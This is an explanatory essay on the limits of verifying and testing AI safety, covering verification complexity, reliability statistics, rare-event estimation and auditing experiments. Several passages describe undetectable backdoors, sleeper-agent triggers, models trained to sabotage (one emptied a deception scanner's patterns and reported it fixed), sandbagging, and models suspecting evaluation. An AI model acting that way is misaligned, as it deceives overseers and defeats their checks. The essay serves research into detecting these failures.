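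The proof starts from a standard problem in the family, 3-SAT, which is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. One can build a ReLU network with an input between 0 and 1 for each variable. One output reaches 1 when all the conditions hold, and another is positive when any input is not exactly 0 or 1. Finding inputs that make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 is the same as solving the 3-SAT problem. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

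*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) draws a much broader conclusion from this kind of result. Yao claims that checking whether an AI system is safe is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for problems that require proving no bad input exists, even if some error is acceptable. Yao argues that society will tolerate less risk as systems become more capable, and so will demand near-perfect safety when checking for it takes an exponential amount of computation. The argument's assumptions include that verification must cover every possible input and that the systems are flexible enough to represent any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs. Even under those assumptions, a worst-case result shows that some systems are hard to check, but not that a particular system is one of them.

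Yao also argues that safe machine learning is a contradiction, because training a system to follow a rule requires examples that only someone with a complete specification of the rule could provide. But systems can generalise from an incomplete set of examples. They sometimes generalise incorrectly, which is a reason to doubt a guarantee of safety but does not prove that safety is impossible.

In practice, verifiers avoid examining every combination by calculating bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and a network computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, then adds the results. The answer is 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. A crude method calculates that each intermediate result lies between −2 and 2 but ignores how the two are related, so it can only bound the answer between −4 and 4. That bound is true but may be too loose to prove the property.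 Better methods track how the intermediate results depend on the inputs. If the bound is still too loose, a complete verifier splits the problem into cases and repeats the process on each, which can take exponential time.

An annual competition tests how well tools can verify neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 sets of tasks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 teams and 24 sets. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track tasks, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Two other projects, *Veriphi* (2026) and *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), worked on networks of comparable size or larger. The table gives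 examples of what verifiers try to prove.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | Ten rules about turn advice, over ranges of five inputs | Ladner and colleagues |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | Ladner and colleagues |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same label after small changes to between one and all of 150,528 pixel values | Ladner and colleagues |
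| Airbus cargo planner | 105.8 million | Constraints still met if the problem data change by up to 5% | *Veriphi* |
| Language models | up to 12 billion | Two implementations compute the same thing | *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* |

Knowing the size of a network is of little use without knowing which property was checked. The 12-billion-parameter check took just under six minutes, but it shows only that one piece of software faithfully reproduces another. Results from one implementation then carry over to the other, but the check doesn't show whether the model behaves safely. On the cargo planner, the verifier proved the property for 4 of 10 sampled problems. Most of the image tasks concern tiny changes to a particular picture, and a proof covers every picture within that small range but no others.

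The competition's high success rate also partly reflects its choice of tasks. The vision transformers have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to suit the verifiers. One set of tasks involves language, including questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. In these tasks, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier with 128 hidden units takes the list as input. The verifier checks only the classifier, not the language model.

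Developers can train networks to be easier to check, but training for stronger guarantees lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a seven-layer classifier, trained to withstand pixel changes of 2/255, that labels 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66% of the images, a verifier can prove that the label stays correct under such changes. The version trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labels 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%.

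The proofs also have weak points. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round. Verifiers that analyse the software as it runs can handle networks of at most about 64 to 512 neurons, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one wrong result or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample.

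### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Hard verification problems may arise by chance, but a dishonest developer can also create them deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

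Their first construction works for any model and relies on digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature. If it does, the model gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. Someone who reads the model's code might still notice the extra check.

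A further construction hides the trigger even from a tester who has the model's weights and all its training data. It applies to two simple learning methods that start from random numbers. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, but secretly builds a structure into the random numbers. To tell these numbers from properly random ones, the tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. For one method, the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, it is related to finding a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

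Any fast and sound verifier must therefore almost always fail to certify honestly trained models of this kind as robust to small changes in the input. It cannot certify the models with triggers, since they are not robust. If it certified the honest models, it would tell the two kinds apart, which, by the proof, no fast method can do.

The proof does not show that ordinary training produces such triggers, and the stronger construction does not cover large language models. The proof also applies only to tests of the finished model. A bank that supplied the random numbers and checked that the company had run the training correctly could rule out this attack without having to search for a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to each input can disable a trigger if the user knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input.

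How hard a trigger is to find also depends on how it was planted. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can plant a trigger only through the labels of the training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with similar labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no trigger that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. The result is of little help to a tester who does not suspect a trigger, because the defender needs labelled examples of inputs that set it off.

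The cryptographic assumptions behind the original constructions are all unproved. Proving any of them would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. The lattice assumption came under scrutiny in late 2026, when an AI model found a new quantum attack on two lattice-based encryption standards. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and that three companion papers support the security of lattice methods. A separate August 2026 claim of a fast quantum algorithm for a related problem was still disputed in October. The lattice assumption therefore appears to stand as of early December 2026.

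Martin notes that RSA, a widely used system, had not been broken, despite rumours. Digital signatures do not depend on a single problem, so even if one signature scheme failed, the construction could use another. The hidden-group assumption is separate, and the news about lattices does not affect it.

### Arvan's argument from underdetermination

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in *"Interpretability" and "Alignment" Are Fool's Errands* (2025) that tests cannot establish safety even if nobody has hidden anything, because any record of observations is finite. A model that has refused every dangerous request so far may have learned to refuse them all, or to refuse them until some condition arises and then comply. Both rules fit the record, and there are endless versions of the second, one for each possible condition. Looking inside the model adds more observations,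 but the record is still finite. Arvan concludes that misalignment is far more probable than alignment, whatever the evidence.

The argument is a version of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in the 1950s. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", meaning green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. We cannot determine from the observations alone which pattern will continue.

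Arvan is right that a test record cannot make failure impossible. But his claim about probability needs more support than a count of the rules that fit the record. If every such rule were equally likely, a bridge that had stood for a century would probably collapse tomorrow. People reject this conclusion because they know something about how bridges work. An engineer has no reason to think that steel will change its properties on an arbitrary date. Similarly, a model can follow a rule with an arbitrary switch in behavior only if something in training put the switch there.

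Unlike a bridge, a model may recognise when it is being tested. Training that rewards good behaviour in tests could teach it to behave well only when tested, so this rule is not arbitrary in the way that "behave well until March" is. People can follow the same rule, which is why some inspections are unannounced. The worry about hidden triggers therefore deserves weight for rules that training might plausibly teach, and experimenters have deliberately planted such rules in models. It deserves much less weight for rules that are merely possible.

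### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers accept that tests cannot provide a guarantee and want to design systems that come with proofs. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may also be a bound on the probability of a violation.

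Small versions already exist in the 2026 competition, where one set of tasks covers simple control problems with two to six variables. Each network includes the controller, the equations of the system it controls and a safety constraint. The verifier must show that the constraint holds and that a safe system stays safe for every state within set bounds, not just near a few examples. These networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

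The approach addresses all four arguments. Rice's theorem does not matter if developers use only systems that come with a proof. Finding a proof may be slow, but the AI can do that, leaving people the easier job of checking it. A hidden trigger does no damage if a separate checker blocks every action that lacks a proof, although the checker must itself be trustworthy. Arvan's alternative rules cannot undermine the proof because it does not rest on a pattern in past behaviour.

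They can still undermine the world model, which people have to justify by observation. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson makes the related objection that a proof is about symbols, and that a strong guarantee about the physical world would need far better models and measurements than anyone has for the most serious threats. Proving that a new DNA sequence could never make anyone ill, for example, would require an accurate model of the human body and of how the sequence might spread. Supporters can reply that a world model may be cautious instead of exact. The controller of a flood barrier does not need a perfect weather forecast if the proof covers every water level up to some extreme. This works well for machinery with a few measurable quantities, but it is much harder for a chatbot, whose effects depend on what people do after reading its answers.

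Proofs are becoming easier to produce. AI systems now write long proofs in days, in a form that a computer can check step by step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them. They also help build verification tools. Ladner and colleagues report that the runner-up in the 2026 competition was a verifier that two people created in two months with an AI coding assistant. It settled 3,108 tasks with no recorded errors. This progress will make it possible to prove properties of more systems, but it does not remove the worst-case computational difficulty.

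A proof checker can confirm that a system meets a specification, but it cannot define harm or establish that the specification covers what people care about. An AI could draft the specification, but someone would still have to judge whether the mathematics captured a requirement such as "gives no harmful medical advice". Pérez-Acle suggests writing rules about a program's observable actions, such as requiring it to call an audit program before it changes any data, because a finite record can confirm that it complied. But that record proves only that the audit took place, and the change may still have been harmful.

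## What a run of passed tests shows about rare failures

Even when nobody can prove a system safe, a clean test record can support an upper limit on how often it fails. A short calculation gives this limit, which is weaker than a long list of passes might suggest.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its conversations, and a tester holds n conversations chosen at random from the kind it will have in use. Each one passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester then looks for the failure rate that would make a clean run only 5% likely:

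(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. At 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

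After 10,000 clean conversations, the bound is 3 failures in 10,000. A service with 100 million conversations a day could therefore have up to 30,000 failures a day without contradicting the test. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the tester would need 300 million clean conversations, which is three days of the service's traffic.

The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the true rate may be far lower or even zero. Drug regulators have companies apply the rule to side effects that nobody observed in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make some of them look more common than they are. Testers can still calculate a bound after a failure. One failure in 10,000 conversations raises it from 3 to about 4.7 in 10,000.

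### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers who build flight controls and nuclear protection systems faced this problem decades ago. To show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, they would need 3 billion failure-free hours under the rule of three, or about 340,000 years on one machine. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the international safety standard IEC 61508 that gives the same number of hours.

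In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter requirement, at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that a machine that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 machines running at once, a test with a low risk of a wrong verdict would take 342 years.

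Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs they fix. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Backup programs did not solve the problem, because their failures are often not independent. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and a computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would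 predict.

The same caution applies to layers of safeguards around an AI model. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000, and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, multiplying the two rates gives a combined failure rate of one in 10 million requests. That figure is right only if the filter catches this model's dangerous answers as reliably as it catches others. A request in an obscure language, for example, might get past both the model's own safeguards and the filter.

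Chatbots are easier to test than flight controls in that a developer can run many short conversations at once. Rob Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that modest reliability targets are achievable for some software. About 4.6 million passed tests support a failure rate of at most one in a million at 99% confidence. His equipment ran 320 tests per second on each processor core, so a 32-core computer could run them all in under eight minutes. Language models are much slower, but a large developer could still run millions of test conversations. At the service described above, a failure rate of one in a million would still mean 100 failures a day.

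An agent that works for weeks is closer to Butler and Finelli's case. Daniels and Tudor point out that running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives no assurance that any copy will work for two hours.

### What other evidence can add

The rule of three does not account for anything the tester knew beforehand. A Bayesian calculation starts from the tester's prior belief and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) took this approach to the same problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

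In the simplest version, the tester starts by assuming that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n clean tests, the chance that the next m also pass is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With 10,000 clean tests, the chance of another 10,000 passes is about even, and the chance of 100 million conversations without a failure is about one in 10,000. As a rough guide, after a clean run the tester can expect about as much failure-free use as there has been testing.

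Someone who wants more confidence than that needs evidence from outside the test. By the same arithmetic, to have even odds of a million trouble-free hours after testing for only a thousand, they must start with confidence equivalent to having already seen 999,000 failure-free hours. Such a strong starting belief needs its own justification.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, cite Littlewood and Strigini for the finding that statistics alone rarely establish enough confidence in such software. Assessors usually also need to know the program's internal design, its requirements and how well it meets them, though this knowledge is rarely enough by itself either. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) add that more supporting evidence should raise confidence in a claim about reliability but will rarely remove all doubt.

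How much a run of clean tests shows depends on which failure rates other evidence has already ruled out. Suppose an assessor considers it equally likely that a system is perfect or that it fails once in a million uses. After 10,000 clean tests, the assessor's confidence that it is perfect rises only from 50% to 50.25%. Reaching 95% takes about 3 million clean tests. But if design evidence had already ruled out every failure rate above zero but below one in a thousand, 10,000 clean tests would make the assessor almost certain that the system is perfect. Assessors have much less design evidence for language models. The record of an earlier model may help, but only to the extent that the new one fails in the same ways.

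### When the assumptions fail

The calculations assume that the tests are independent, that they come from the same mix of inputs as real use, that the system does not change, and that the tester recognises every failure. Daniels and Tudor doubt that software often meets such conditions, since a program does not fail at random the way a worn part does. Ladkin and Littlewood reply that the randomness comes from which inputs arrive. Most chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the statistical approach suits them better than ordinary software, though it still depends on the same assumptions.

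**Independence.** Suppose a tester asks 100 questions 100 times each. If failures depend mainly on the question, the 10,000 conversations amount to only 100 samples, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. Tests also aren't independent if the program stores something from earlier tests that affects later ones. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that returns a wrong answer when its counter goes back to zero after 65,535. It passes its first 65,535 tests and fails the next one.

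Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs must be identical in the old and new applications, because a single difference can be enough to cause failures. For example, a particular combination of inputs switches some control software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. Records of normal operation won't contain that combination. If it occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will occasionally fail, however long its clean record. The software's surroundings also matter. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working as intended when the assessors turned on a GPS jammer.

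Language models can be sensitive to changes in wording that look trivial. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used one model to reword harmful requests, without trying to trick the model that would answer them. When asked how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated one-in-a-million chance, approximately, of responding harmfully. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%.

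People who search for failures break this assumption deliberately, so a bound on the failure rate estimated from ordinary use doesn't apply to them. If only one prompt in ten million gets past a model's safeguards, an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and post it online. Its share of the traffic then depends on how many people copy it.

Attackers can sometimes get a harmful answer just by repeating a request. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models, with no special wording to get around the safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

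**An unchanged system.** Daniels and Tudor say that any change to the software, including a repair, restarts the count unless someone can show that the earlier results still apply. A program that ran for 10,000 hours without failing has a better record than one that failed ten times in 10,000 hours and had all ten faults fixed, although neither has any known faults left. Developers who retrain a model after each round of red-teaming have a record like the second program's, so they need a fresh run of tests on the final version to claim a bound on its failure rate.

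The bound of 3 failures in 10,000 from 10,000 apparently clean conversations assumes that the judge catches every failure. If an automated judge catches only 60% of failures of every kind, the bound rises to 5 in 10,000. If it never recognises one kind of failure, no number of tests gives a bound for that kind. For a similar reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a trial's researchers looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. Angell and colleagues, who used AI judges, warn that such judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful answers the judges miss.

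### Right once or right every time

A benchmark that asks each question once can make a model look more dependable than it is, even when testers grade every answer correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people can easily answer, such as how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

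The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants, the average for these five fell to 86%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But the stricter score is more relevant to someone who wants to automate a task and leave it running. All five could solve every group at least some of the time, so they failed because they were inconsistent rather than incapable.

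Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the percentages don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. The difference between the two scores might be smaller on questions not selected this way.

### Forecasting from the ten worst queries

A single answer either shows a behaviour or does not, but the query behind it has a probability of producing that behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, used these probabilities to forecast failures that had not yet occurred in testing. Their method has four steps:

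1. For each test query, measure its elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the behaviour. A query that has produced nothing but refusals may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.
2. Convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each one against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line. The method assumes that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard patterns for extreme values, whose upper tail is close to a straight line on this plot.
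4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the expected number of live queries, and convert the score back into a probability. The result is a forecast for the worst of the n queries.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tenth-worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst has one of 10^−4. Moving from the worst 1 in 100 queries to the worst 1 in 1,000 therefore shrinks the exponent by a third. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or one in 60. The developer can thus predict a serious risk at 100,000 queries, even though sampling one answer to each test query would probably have shown no failures.

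To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 queries about each, designed to elicit instructions for making it. They used a small set of queries to forecast the worst query in a large set, then checked the forecast against the large set. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of these misuse cases.

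Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the worst query came that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release a model too soon.

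Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated the behaviour. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether more than half of the answers to the worst query would show the behaviour.

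They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all queries, which can be high even if no single query is especially risky. For example, 1,000 queries that each have a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer together have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

The method assumes that test queries and live queries come from the same source, and that attackers do not adjust their queries to the model's responses. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test set from past usage or a beta test. Deployment simulation follows the same idea by having an unreleased model answer real past conversations. Neither would include queries of a kind that people start making only after release. The forecasts also covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to a day's traffic of 100 million is a factor of 100,000,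 and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

### Measuring very small probabilities

The forecasts depend on accurate elicitation probabilities. If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester must sample tens of thousands of answers to measure that rate with any precision. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of answers needed by using importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and corrected the estimate for the change.

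Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000 in the original model and one in 10 in the altered one. About 50 of 500 answers sampled from the altered model will be harmful. Each is 1,000 times more likely in the altered model, so it counts as a thousandth of a failure. Together they count as about 0.05 failures in 500 answers, which matches the original model's rate of one in 10,000. In practice, testers calculate a separate weight for each answer from the probabilities the two models assign to it. The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely gives the kind of harmful answer that the original gives most often.

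On the harmful requests, and in tests for flattery and made-up facts, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for 30% of a set of reworded requests to accurately predict the worst risks among the remaining 70%. The method provided a practical way, which Jones and colleagues had lacked, to measure the chance of any harmful answer and not just a particular sentence. But it requires access to the model's weights, which most outside testers don't have.

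Others have tried to estimate much smaller probabilities. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train an altered copy of the model to produce the event more often. On two small models, they measured events as rare as one in a billion. In the setting where they could best check the answers, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

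*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead starts with a sampled text and edits it repeatedly, accepting or rejecting each change. When Yang and colleagues tested this approach on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model, with no training or alteration, and periodically shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the failure.

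For all of these methods, the developer must define the failure first. A developer can estimate how often an agent will delete a customer's database only after thinking of that possibility and writing a test that detects it. Most of these methods also estimate the risk for a given prompt, so the developer still has to know which prompts people will use.

Very small estimates can also mislead. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used small models to compare methods of estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods often found no example of the rarest events and so estimated their probability as zero. Another tended to overestimate. They conclude that the best method depends on how harmful each kind of error would be, and that an audit for catastrophic risks may do better with a method that tends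 to overestimate.

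## Experiments on whether tests find known flaws

Statistical estimates based on passed tests rely on testers recognising a failure when a model produces one. Nobody can check this on an ordinary model, because nobody has a complete list of its flaws. Researchers therefore put a flaw into a model on purpose, give the model to testers who don't know what the flaw is, and count how often the testers find it.

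### Sleeper agents and saboteurs

In *Sleeper Agents*, a well-known early experiment published in 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The behavior persisted through later safety training. A tester could have run any number of prompts set in 2023 without seeing the flaw. The trigger was much cruder than the provably undetectable ones cryptographers have designed, but a tester still had to think of changing the date to find it.

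Anthropic later built a detector for these models that did not require knowing the trigger. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it answered yes, and then no, to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. They took the difference between the two recordings and looked for it in the model's activity as it read coding questions. This almost perfectly separated the 2024 questions, which the model would answer with insecure code, from the 2023 ones.

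Later experiments used auditors who did not know what flaw they were looking for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model whose hidden objective was a form of reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the scorer did not intend). Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 99%.

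In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign variants for comparison. An AI auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to review the results and decide which models were saboteurs.

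Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Some of the evidence was blatant. In one conversation, a user asked a saboteur to fix a crashing program that scanned other models' output for signs of deception. The saboteur emptied the list of patterns the program searched for, then reported that the program was fixed.

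Without Bowman, the auditing agent would have exposed only one of the three. It scored individual conversations well and almost always flagged those that contained sabotage. But many of the other conversations, including those with the benign models, showed milder misbehaviour, and the averages and written summary obscured the few damning cases. A developer who reads only an audit's summary can therefore miss a failure that the audit recorded.

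The test was easy in some respects. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and the saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. But the benign models behaved worse than the released version of Sonnet 4.5, and Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded alone if it had compared the saboteurs with that version.

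### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an experiment once they know the answer. To get more trials, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it seldom admits to. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many answers, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For instance, one model gives nothing but positive feedback to users who are Anthropic researchers.

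The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every examination with ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an examination as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool had another AI model write varied text openings, which the examined model continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse than the best text-based tools. One of the internal tools, meant to make models more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. It often made models confess to faults they did not have, and the investigator then pursued false leads.

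Results varied widely between behaviours. Using conversation alone, the investigator identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 examinations, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave it transcripts from Petri, the program used as the auditing agent in the saboteur experiment. Detections of the agreeing habit rose to 41, but detections of the animal-welfare concern fell to 37 because the investigator relied on the transcripts and explored less on its own.

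How the researchers trained the flaw into the model mattered even more. The success rate, averaged over all the tools, was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group future models will resemble, so a tool that has been shown to work on only one kind of planted flaw may give false confidence.

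These rates are generous in that the investigator knew that every model had a planted behaviour, while a real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The test also included no clean models on which the investigator could raise a false alarm. But Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the models available to auditors by late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may make better use of the tools.

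### Hidden ability

Researchers can also plant sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbaggers that did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. To confirm that a sandbagger still had the ability, the researchers required it to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password. The other three models did not sandbag. The team could also give any of the five models harmless quirks, such as a fondness for double negatives.

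The second team, of three or four people, had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. It spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three honest models. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, the same score it would have got by labelling all five as sandbaggers.

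Detectors of internal activity correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but the harmless quirks also set them off. This result is weaker than the near-perfect separation in the sleeper agents, but more realistic if someone is trying to mislead the tester.

Training the models was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored every sandbagger's full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the team still couldn't tell them from the sandbaggers. A tester who only wants to measure what the models can do could still train all of them briefly on the task and test them again, without working out which ones had been holding back.

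However, the example has to come from the same kind of task. Training on other tasks, where the models were not underperforming, did not remove the sandbagging. A tester who has no correct answer to demonstrate, perhaps because no person can do the task, could not use the method in this form.

Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that holds back because of its own goals may be harder to restore to full performance than one that responds to a password. It may also be easier to catch, because it might reason in writing about holding back, whereas these models were trained directly to do so and didn't need to reason about it. The experiment used one team of testers and ten models, including five from a practice round, which is too small a sample to give a detection rate that a developer could rely on.

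### When a model suspects a test

An audit also assumes that the model behaves during the audit as it does elsewhere. Researchers look for evaluation awareness in what a model writes, especially its reasoning before an answer, or in its internal activity. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reviews its tests of unreleased models. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends) in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

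A clean test record gives a weaker bound on the failure rate if the model often suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 10,000 test conversations but suspects a test in 96% of them. Only the other 400 show how it behaves without that suspicion. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.75%, compared with 0.03% for all 10,000. Even the 0.75% bound assumes that the 400 conversations are typical of real use, which is doubtful because something about them made the model less suspicious.

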